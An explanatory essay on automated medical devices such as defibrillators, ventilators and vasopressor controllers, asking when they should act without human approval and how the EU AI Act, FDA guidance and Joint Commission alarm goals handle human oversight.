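Wrong shocks are still a serious problem, because the patient is often awake. Kovacs and colleagues describe shocks to conscious people as often painful and traumatising, and cite research linking wrong shocks to a worse outlook. How often they happen depends heavily on how the doctor programs the device. MADIT-RIT, a 2012 trial, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different settings. With conventional settings, which treated rhythms above 170 beats a minute within a few seconds, about 20% of patients had at least one wrong treatment (a shock or pacing). Raising the threshold to 200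 beats cut this to about 4%, and waiting 60 seconds before treating rhythms between 170 and 199 cut it to about 5%. About half as many patients died with the higher threshold as with conventional settings.

Even when nobody is there to approve treatment, a device can wait before treating a moderately fast rhythm. Acting as fast as possible was the wrong policy for these rhythms because many of them stop by themselves or were never dangerous.

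Backup ventilation is a less drastic example of the same arrangement. In some modes, a ventilator only assists breaths that the patient starts. A timer restarts with each breath. If it runs out, typically after about 20 seconds, the ventilator starts giving breaths at a preset rate and sounds an alarm, so by the time the nurse learns that the patient stopped breathing, the machine has already taken over.

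If a ventilator gives a backup breath to a patient who was only pausing, the extra breath may be uncomfortable but rarely does harm. Failing to detect that breathing has stopped is worse. This can happen when a leak in the tubing registers as the patient trying to breathe, so the timer keeps restarting and the backup breaths never begin. Withholding backup breaths from a comparison group would be hard to justify, so the case for them rests on physiology rather than trials.

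The alarm matters even though the patient is breathing again. He may have had too much sedative or be bleeding into his brain, and the backup breaths treat neither. If staff come to assume that the alarm means a problem has already been solved, the backup can hide the cause, just as a vasopressor controller can hide a worsening infection.

### A setting the machine will not allow

Anaesthesia machines often mix oxygen with nitrous oxide. If the anaesthetist turned off the oxygen and left the nitrous oxide running, the patient could suffer brain damage within minutes. Older machines allowed this. Modern ones have a guard that links the two flows, mechanically or electronically, to keep oxygen at about a quarter of the mixture or more. If the flows are 1 litre of oxygen and 3 litres of nitrous oxide a minute and the anaesthetist halves the oxygen, the guard cuts the nitrous oxide to 1.5 litres.

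The guard passes the time test because it acts before any danger exists, with nothing to detect in the patient and no alarm to answer. It very rarely acts wrongly, since hardly anyone needs gas with less oxygen than ordinary air. Doctors have occasionally given such gas to newborns with certain heart defects, but with other equipment. The guard's benefit is hard to count because nobody records the accidents that its linked valves prevented.

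But the guard controls only the mixture leaving the valves. If somebody has connected the wrong gas to the oxygen pipe, the guard will keep that gas at a quarter of the mixture. It can also fail to protect a patient who breathes recycled gas at a low flow. Suppose the machine supplies 0.25 litres of oxygen and 0.75 litres of nitrous oxide a minute, and the patient consumes all the oxygen supplied. The share of oxygen in the circuit then falls far below 21%, even though the guard is working. An oxygen sensor in the breathing circuit has to detect both problems, so the patient again depends on someone responding to an alarm.

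Blocking works for oxygen because one limit fits nearly every patient. A fixed ceiling on a vasopressor would sometimes stop a nurse from giving a dose the patient needed, so pumps generally let nurses override some limits after a warning.

### When waiting is worth it

The choice between acting at once and waiting for a person comes down to a comparison. The device should act at once if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

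where *p* is the chance that the detection is right, *B* is the harm avoided by not waiting, and *C* is the harm of a wrong action. This has the same shape as the rule for when a nurse should respond to an alarm, but here the device bears the burden of being right.

Take the AED first, and measure harm in percentage points of survival. About 96% of its recommendations are correct. If waiting for somebody to approve the shock takes a minute, *B* is about 3 points. A wrong shock to a person in cardiac arrest seems to do little, so suppose *C* is 1 point:

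0.96 × 3 = 2.88, compared with 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

The automated external defibrillator (AED) should act at once. Waiting would be better only if a wrong shock lowered the chance of survival by more than 72 percentage points, which is hardly possible.

For the vest, about 1% of alarms are right, and the wait is 30 seconds, so *B* is about 1.5 points. The wearer is probably awake, and a shock would hurt and frighten him and could, rarely, disturb a normal rhythm. Suppose all that is as bad as losing half a point of survival:

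0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, compared with 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

Now waiting wins easily. It would win even if a wrong shock were only as bad as a 1 in 6,000 risk of death.

After 30 seconds of sirens with nobody pressing the buttons, the same rule now favors giving the shock. Based on the four studies, the chance that the shock is right has risen to around 73%. If the wearer is alone, waiting any longer could eliminate his whole chance of survival, perhaps 50 points, which makes the left side about 36 and the right side about 0.1. The veto period works because the wearer's failure to press the buttons quickly provides evidence that the shock is right.

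A device can also gather such evidence itself. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) tested an AED that analyses the rhythm during chest compressions, which distort the signal. This analysis alone wrongly indicated a shock in 13.5% of checks on hearts with no electrical activity. The AED therefore has the rescuer pause compressions while it takes a clean five-second reading and decides again. In the 285 patients, the second reading rejected all of these errors, though each false indication typically interrupted compressions for 10 seconds. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, but the result is plausible, and five seconds is much less than any human approval would take.

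The rule is incomplete, partly because a correct detection doesn't always call for action. In 89 of the 111 real episodes in the Swiss registry, the vest identified the rhythm correctly, but the patient was still well enough to stop the shock. Treating *p* as the chance that a shock is *needed* would make the case for having the vest wait even stronger.

It also leaves out consent. A patient may have refused resuscitation, in which case a shock for correctly identified ventricular fibrillation is still wrong. Implanted defibrillators raise this problem at the end of life, because they can keep shocking a dying person until someone turns off the shock function.

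Reversibility matters too. A pump that suspends insulin by mistake can restart it a few minutes later with little harm, but nobody can undo a shock. *C* could include this difference, but a single average hides the rare wrong action that does permanent damage. The rule also treats each decision as separate. A software fault could make thousands of implants misread the same signal and harm many patients at once, and the error rate measured before the fault would not help predict that harm.

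Finally, *p* depends on which patients are connected to the device. An AED gets 96% because rescuers attach it only to people who have collapsed. If the same software monitored everyone in a waiting room, most of its recommendations would soon be false, for the same reason that alarms for rare events are usually false. Rescuers therefore make an important decision when they choose whom to connect, even if the AED is fully automatic.

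### Control before and after the shock

When no one can respond in time, people have to make the decisions beforehand. A doctor judges whether a patient's risk justifies an implanted defibrillator, and the patient agrees or refuses. The doctor then programs the heart rate at which the device acts, how long it waits and whether it tries pacing first. The vest in the Swiss registry normally started its checks at 150 beats a minute for ventricular tachycardia and 200 for fibrillation. Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias compare these settings to a prescription, because physicians should decide in advance under which circumstances the device will react, and how.

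*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes something similar for power grids and other infrastructure. It accepts full automation where people are physically too slow, such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, if designers have built in safety limits and a fallback. It reserves a separate arrangement, "human-in-command", mainly for crises and strategic choices. There, people set the goals, limits and thresholds for escalation, and the machine works within them. An implanted defibrillator combines the two, since it acts alone within seconds but follows limits that a doctor chose for one patient.

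Other people exercise control afterwards. The vest sends its recordings to a network where the doctor can read them. A doctor who sees repeated alarms caused by signal noise can have the vest refitted, and one who sees a wrong shock from an implant can raise its threshold. Reviewers can also find faults that affect more than one patient, as Hulleman and colleagues did when they traced the 47-year-old's shock to his AED's unusually low threshold.

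An obvious objection is that none of this gives anyone control over the individual act. The doctor who programmed an implant in March does not decide whether it gives a shock in August. She doesn't know that the patient is driving, or that a wire has started to break and is sending false signals. A later review can't undo the shock. Calling this "human control" could let a manufacturer or hospital claim oversight that no one exercises when the device acts.

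The objection is right that advance control does not let anyone control the shock itself. But requiring approval at that moment would not give the patient a better decision. A patient who collapses alone would get no shock at all. If a rescuer is present, he generally can't read a heart rhythm and presses the button because a recorded voice tells him to. Decisions made in advance are more thoughtful because the doctor has time to look at the evidence and the patient, who will be unconscious when the shock comes, can take part.

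This reply holds only for devices whose behaviour a doctor can describe beforehand. A defibrillator has a narrow trigger and very few possible actions, and researchers have measured how often it is wrong, so a patient who consents to one has a fair idea of what he is agreeing to. A controller that learned its dosing from hospital records may choose among many doses in situations that no one listed, so a doctor who switches it on can specify much less of what she is agreeing to. Fixed limits help, because she can at least approve the largest dose it may give and how fast the dose may change.

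Someone also has to keep decisions made in advance up to date. A threshold that suited a patient at age 60 may be wrong after a new drug or another heart attack, and a patient who wanted every possible treatment may later want none. Unless a doctor asks the patient again, the implant will keep following the earlier decision.

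## What regulators require and whether oversight rules work

A nurse's ability to check or stop a device depends partly on what the law requires manufacturers and hospitals to provide. The European Union has the most explicit rule, Article 14 of its AI Act, but it won't apply to medical devices before August 2028. The United States has no equivalent federal law. The FDA regulates devices and publishes advice for manufacturers, and the Joint Commission sets alarm rules for the hospitals it accredits.

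| Rule | Who has to act | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Law | Due to apply to devices from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | Law | Same date |
| FDA guidance on closed-loop controllers | Manufacturer | Nonbinding | Final since 2023 |
| FDA guidance on decision-support software | Software developer | Nonbinding reading of a binding statute | Final since January 2026 |
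| Joint Commission alarm goal | Hospital | Condition of accreditation | In effect since January 2026 |

### Article 14 at the bedside

Suppose a patient with a severe infection is on a vasopressor controller that learned its dosing from hospital records. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text of July 2026), the manufacturer must design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. *Article 14* does not require anyone to approve each dose. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the manufacturer can build them in or specify them for the hospital to carry out. A nurse who supervises the controller and can intervene may therefore be enough.

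The article then lists what the supervisor must be able to do, starting with understanding the system's abilities and limits and monitoring it well enough to detect anomalies. This nurse should know, for example, that the controller can't distinguish a worsening infection from a leaking infusion tube, since both make the dose rise. She also needs to see the dose over time, so a device that showed only the current pressure and infusion rate arguably wouldn't comply.

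Article 14 also requires that the nurse be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is probably the weakest item on the list, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The physicians who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had 20 hours of training in using AI. If the patient's pressure sensor is 10 cm too low and the screen shows 65, a nurse who knows about automation bias still has no reason to doubt the number. A manufacturer might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, or it could make the device request a cuff reading whenever the dose falls unexpectedly. The cuff reading would help much more, but Article 14 doesn't require it.

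The output can be hard to interpret correctly. A dose of 0.41 is alarming if the patient needed 0.08 at breakfast, but much less so if he has been stable on it for two days. Early-warning scores are also easy to misread. A Deterioration Index of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of dying. Before RWJBarnabas introduced its notifications, 23.1% of the patients who scored that high died in hospital.

The supervisor must also be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it does. The nurse can largely reverse a norepinephrine dose, though not a defibrillator's shock. But an override button helps little if hospital policy makes her wait for a doctor's order before changing the dose. Article 26 addresses this by requiring the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training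 and authority, and to support them.

Finally, she has to be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. Most industrial machines are safe when switched off, but switching off this patient's pump could be fatal, so the button should do what fallback mode does and leave the pump running at a fixed rate. The rough equivalent for most implanted defibrillators is a magnet held over the chest, which suspends the shocks. This helps a doctor who sees the device misfiring, but not a patient who is alone.

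All of these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualification is sensible, because without it the law could forbid any AI-based device that has to act within seconds, but it also makes a breach hard to identify. Article 14 sets no maximum response time, no limit on how many patients one person may supervise, and no minimum share of faults that supervisors must catch. It is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. A similar rule would not work for a dose that changes every minute.

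### Which devices the AI Act covers

These requirements apply only if the controller counts as an AI system. The Act's definition covers software that infers how to produce its outputs and excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A controller trained on hospital records would be covered, but a classic PID controller probably would not. This distinction is odd because the nurse has the same job with both and can overlook a rising dose on either.

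An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation puts closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators in its highest risk class, so they need this assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software used only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. An alarm filter should still count, even if its manufacturer describes it as a way to make wards quieter, because silencing a true alarm endangers the patient.

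### Postponed to August 2028, and perhaps for good

These duties were originally due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 under the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 113*). The July amendment moved the date to 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

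Many devices will be exempt for longer, because a model already on the market by that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a controller in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include those made for some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could also discourage improvements. A manufacturer might decide not to add a dose history to an old controller if the change were large enough to trigger all of the Act's requirements.

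The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can relax the AI Act because other product law protects people equally well. This power covers Article 14 and most of the other duties on manufacturers. It doesn't cover Article 26, so the Commission can't use it to excuse hospitals from assigning competent supervisors.

A larger change may follow if medical devices move from Section A to Section B, the AI Act's two lists of product laws. Products under Section A must meet both the Act's high-risk requirements and their own sector's rules. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B, and lawmakers are supposed to write similar requirements into the sector's rules. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A. In March, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned against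 amendments in the European Parliament that would have moved devices too, leaving them labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful high-risk obligations.

But the European Commission had already proposed the same move in December 2025, in a separate bill to revise the device regulations. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the bill would make device law the main framework for medical AI. The Commission would then write AI requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the member states.

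In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe argues on manufacturers' behalf that device law already requires them to deal with risks from software, and that the assessors who check devices under that law could also check the AI requirements in their full clinical context. This argument is reasonable as it applies to manufacturers' duties. Whether a stop button leaves a patient safe depends on the drug and the disease, and people who assess infusion pumps are probably better placed to judge that than general AI specialists.

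The German Medical Association (2026) points out that device law has no concept of a deployer. If devices left the AI Act, hospitals' duties to assign supervisors, control the input data and report incidents would therefore have no clear place in device law. The bill would only require the Commission to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements when it writes the new rules. The association wants the Commission to be required to include them, with human oversight and deployers' duties named explicitly. It also wants devices to stay under the AI Act until the replacement rules apply. MedTech Europe accepts that the worry about a gap is legitimate.

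On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee backed a version of the bill by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove AI requirements that duplicate device law and have the Commission propose tailored rules. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which partly meets the doctors' objection. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such testing, but the warning may still be right.

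The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states would follow. For now, the legal date is 2 August 2028, but Article 14 may never apply directly to a ventilator or a vasopressor controller, and its replacement would depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

### Software that escapes FDA's device rules

In the United States, the question for much advisory software is whether FDA regulates it as a device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exclusion. Software has to meet four conditions to escape:

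- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as an ECG.
- It displays or analyses medical information, for instance a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend her to rely mainly on the software.

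Applied to the equipment around the patient, the conditions give these results:

| Software | Does it escape? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that shows the sepsis guideline beside his test results | Probably | The doctor can read the guideline and check the match |
| Monitor software that detects ventricular tachycardia | No | It analyses the ECG signal |
| Vasopressor controller | No | It analyses the pressure signal and gives the drug itself |
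| App that advises his family after he goes home | No | The exclusion covers only advice to professionals |
| Early-warning score | Depends on the design | Staff must be able to see why the score is high, and some inputs may count as signals |

The last condition makes a clinician's ability to check the software a reason for FDA not to regulate it as a device. This is reasonable if clinicians do check, but in the simulation by Festor and colleagues, physicians paid no significant extra attention to the AI's explanations when its dose was unsafe. Patient safety depends on whether doctors review the software's reasoning, but the statutory test is whether the developer intends them to. A developer can therefore meet the condition by showing all the reasoning and sincerely intending doctors to review it, even if most doctors accept the recommendation without reading the reasoning.

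Urgency makes the problem worse. In its 2022 guidance, FDA said that software for time-critical decisions didn't qualify for the exclusion, partly because people in a hurry are more prone to automation bias. The January 2026 guidance replaced that version, and law firms disagree about how it treats urgent decisions. The statute itself settles part of the question, since guidance can't change it. A doctor can independently review a recommendation only if:

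Time needed to review the basis < time before she has to act

Suppose a clinician needs three minutes to read why a program recommends more norepinephrine. She has time if the patient's blood pressure has been drifting for hours, but not if it has just collapsed. In a collapse, she has to rely on the program or ignore it in practice. Software intended for such emergencies would have trouble meeting the last condition, that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, even if FDA had never mentioned urgency. But intensive care software is often useful in both situations, so a developer could describe it as a tool for the slower one and leave hospitals to use it in emergencies.

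FDA's guidance on closed-loop controllers covers the device that itself gives the drug. The guidance is nonbinding, so a manufacturer can legally ignore its advice on displays or fallback modes, but must still convince the agency some other way that the device is safe enough to sell.

### The Joint Commission's alarm goal

The FDA and Article 14 of the AI Act mainly address device makers, while the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) address hospitals. The commission's two-part alarm goal, NPG.01.05.01, took effect in January 2026. It succeeded an earlier alarm goal, NPSG.06.01.01, when the commission replaced its National Patient Safety Goals.

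The hospital first has to identify its most important alarm signals. It must consider the views of its doctors and departments, the risk to patients if nobody responds or the alarm malfunctions, its own history of incidents, and published guidelines. It must also consider whether each signal is necessary or just adds to noise and alarm fatigue. Under these criteria, an alarm that reports the end of automatic vasopressor control should rank near the top, even though it may look the same on the screen as any other loose-sensor alarm.

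The hospital then needs written policies for the alarms it has chosen. These must cover suitable settings, when staff may disable an alarm or change its limits, and who may do either. They must also cover how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and how they check that an alarm works and that people can detect it.

Who may change an alarm setting can matter more than the setting itself. A policy that let the bedside nurse raise the limit to 150 would probably have prevented most of the UCSF patient's 15,433 heart-rate alarms in six days. If only a doctor could change it, the alarms would have continued until the nurse found one. But a nurse who could change the limit freely could also keep raising it as a patient got worse. The goal leaves this choice to each hospital, which seems right, since a ward with a doctor always present can manage with a stricter rule than one without.

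The goal doesn't set a maximum number of alarms or a response time, and it doesn't require hospitals to measure either. An inspector can read a policy in an afternoon, but timing responses requires cameras or good records. A hospital could therefore meet the goal on paper while patients on some wards wait ten minutes for a response. The older goal required hospitals to educate staff about the alarm systems they use, but the new alarm goal does not. This omission is unfortunate, since one nurse said that nobody had ever taught her what the ventilator alarm sounds like.

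A companion goal, NPG.01.05.02, requires written criteria for the early warning signs of deterioration and for what staff should do about them. It doesn't require a rapid response team, and having one isn't enough to meet it.

### Duties that people can't perform

Critics argue that rules like these assume abilities that people don't have. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. Green also argued that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms on the assurance that somebody will catch the errors.

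His subject was government decisions such as those in courts and welfare offices, but the point carries over to equipment and is easy to put in numbers:

Faults that reach the patient = all faults × (1 − share caught in time)

Suppose a hospital's controllers have 20 dangerous faults a year. If the manufacturer assumes that nurses will catch 95% of them, it expects one to reach a patient. If nurses actually catch 60%, eight will, which is eight times the risk the hospital thought it was accepting. Article 14 makes this mistake easy because it requires manufacturers to enable oversight but not to show how often it works.

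*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls a related error the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to make up for what an algorithm does badly and expect the strengths of both, but they may get the weaknesses of both. A nurse overseeing a vasopressor controller brings judgement that the software lacks, but the software also takes away the practice and attention that her judgement depends on.

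Bainbridge made much the same argument about factories in 1983. The legal scholars add that the law often creates these arrangements, sometimes by accident, and rarely states what the person is there to do.

### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident in a highly automated system, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators' errors although the automation had contributed to them.

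The failure of the patient's pressure sensor at 13:04 could easily lead to such a case. Suppose he starts to bleed while the pump is in fallback mode, and the nurse arrives too late, at 13:14. An investigator who starts from the device's log will see the alarm at 13:04, her first button press at 13:14, and a ten-minute delay that seems to be her fault. The log doesn't show that she was resuscitating her other patient, that the hospital had assigned her both, or that the manufacturer had given the alarm the same sound as a loose finger clip.

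A hospital's own policy can make this worse if it requires staff to respond promptly to every alarm. At UCSF's alarm load, a nurse with two patients would hear about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift, so she would break the rule many times a day. The hospital would probably ignore these violations until a patient died, and could then cite the rule she broke.

The Joint Commission's other goals offer staff some protection. Hospitals must give staff a way to report failures without fear of retaliation, thoroughly analyze serious events, and support the staff involved by focusing on the process instead of blaming individuals. Staff remain accountable for negligence, so how well this protects them depends on who decides whether a ten-minute delay was negligent.

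Liability law affects who pays when a patient is harmed. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks most state-law claims over the design of devices that went through the FDA's full approval process. Patients can still sue over many devices that reached the market by other routes. When they can't sue the manufacturer, the hospital and its staff are the obvious alternative.

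In Europe, the bill to revise the device regulations would delete the requirement that manufacturers have enough financial cover to meet claims. It would also end the joint liability of the representatives whom foreign manufacturers must appoint in the EU. The German Medical Association opposes both changes and suggests compulsory insurance. It cites the scandal over PIP breast implants, in which French law required the manufacturer to be insured but the policy didn't cover victims outside France. The association argues persuasively that if lawmakers relax the checks before a device reaches patients, they should make it easier for patients to claim compensation afterwards.

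### Nurses' power to override

An oversight rule also depends on the person at the bedside being allowed to overrule the machine. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) describe nurses who often have to work with untested AI tools and get no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. The report opens with Susan, a nurse who spends a week looking for someone who could override the scheduling software that put her on a shift she had asked not to work.

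Susan is fictional, a composite of what real nurses described, so her story can't show how often nurses lack the power to override. The software in her story assigns shifts and doesn't treat patients, so the story also isn't evidence that nurses can't override a ventilator. Wells and Park built their inventory of AI tools from focus groups with nurses and from industry and news sources, then refined it with feedback from workshops. This method can find problems that a company wouldn't advertise, but it can't reliably show how common they are, because nurses with a grievance may be more willing to join a focus group. The institute is also openly critical of the AI industry, and the report calls the spread of these tools haphazard and "seemingly covert".

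Scheduling affects oversight at the bedside. In the 2017 Philadelphia study, nurses with a single patient responded three times as fast as those with more. If software sets the number of nurses on a shift and nobody on the ward can override it, it may affect the supervision of a vasopressor controller more than any button on the device does. Article 14 covers the controller's button but applies to the scheduling software only if that software is itself high-risk.

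### The case for keeping the rules

The German Medical Association argues that physicians are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment, so they must be able to oversee all of it, including a machine-learning system's recommendations. It says they can't delegate this oversight to AI. This is largely right as a statement of legal responsibility, but it doesn't answer Green, because physicians may be unable to oversee these systems even if they have a duty to do so.

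Imperfect oversight still catches errors. The physicians in the dosing simulation said they would stop most of the unsafe doses, though also some of the safe ones. A safeguard that caught even half of a controller's dangerous faults would be well worth having, as long as the manufacturer didn't rely on it to catch them all. Green's evidence is a strong reason not to treat human oversight as grounds for approving a dangerous device, but a much weaker reason to remove that oversight.

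If the oversight rules were abolished, the nurse would still be at the bedside when the controller stopped, and families and courts would still ask what she did. But manufacturers might no longer have to give her a readable display and a safe way to stop the device, and hospitals might no longer have to train her. Elish's argument therefore supports enforcing these duties more strictly. The AI Act is better designed in this respect than its critics sometimes acknowledge, because the deployer is normally the hospital, not the individual nurse.

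The defence fails where oversight is impossible. If a device must act within 15 seconds and the nearest person is three minutes away, naming that person as its supervisor protects only the manufacturer. In such cases, the regulator should require the device to be safe without supervision.

### Making oversight work

Crootof, Kaminski and Price recommend regulating the person and the machine together, starting with a clear statement of the person's role. What a nurse overseeing the vasopressor controller needs depends on that role. To catch wrong doses, she needs an independent pressure reading. To take over after a fault, she needs to be nearby and have kept up her skills. If she must answer to the family for the treatment, she needs the authority to change it. A rule that requires only "human oversight" lets a hospital assume that she can do all of this while also caring for a second patient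 in the next room.

Green would require an institution to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed, before adopting it. The public would then have a say in the decision. Hospitals are unlikely to put infusion pumps to a public vote, but they could demand the evidence. The Joint Commission already requires hospitals to choose one high-risk process at least every 18 months and assess how it could fail. The handover from a closed-loop controller would be a good candidate.

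Of the main changes of 2026, the German doctors' amendments and the health committee's rules for hospitals would keep some duties on organisations that use AI, while the July amendment loosened another. Organisations that supply or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. This is easier on small companies, but training that staff don't have to pass is a weak safeguard for patients on drugs such as norepinephrine.

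None of these changes would require anyone to measure whether oversight works. A regulator could require this fairly simply. The manufacturer would state how quickly somebody has to respond when automatic control stops, and support that figure with takeover tests using unexpected faults. The hospital would then measure its own response times, including at night, before using the device on a ward. If the manufacturer's limit were five minutes, the Philadelphia intensive care unit would meet it with its median response of 3.3 minutes but fail on its slower responses. A quarter of the potentially critical alarms that sounded with no clinician in the room went unanswered for more than 14 minutes.
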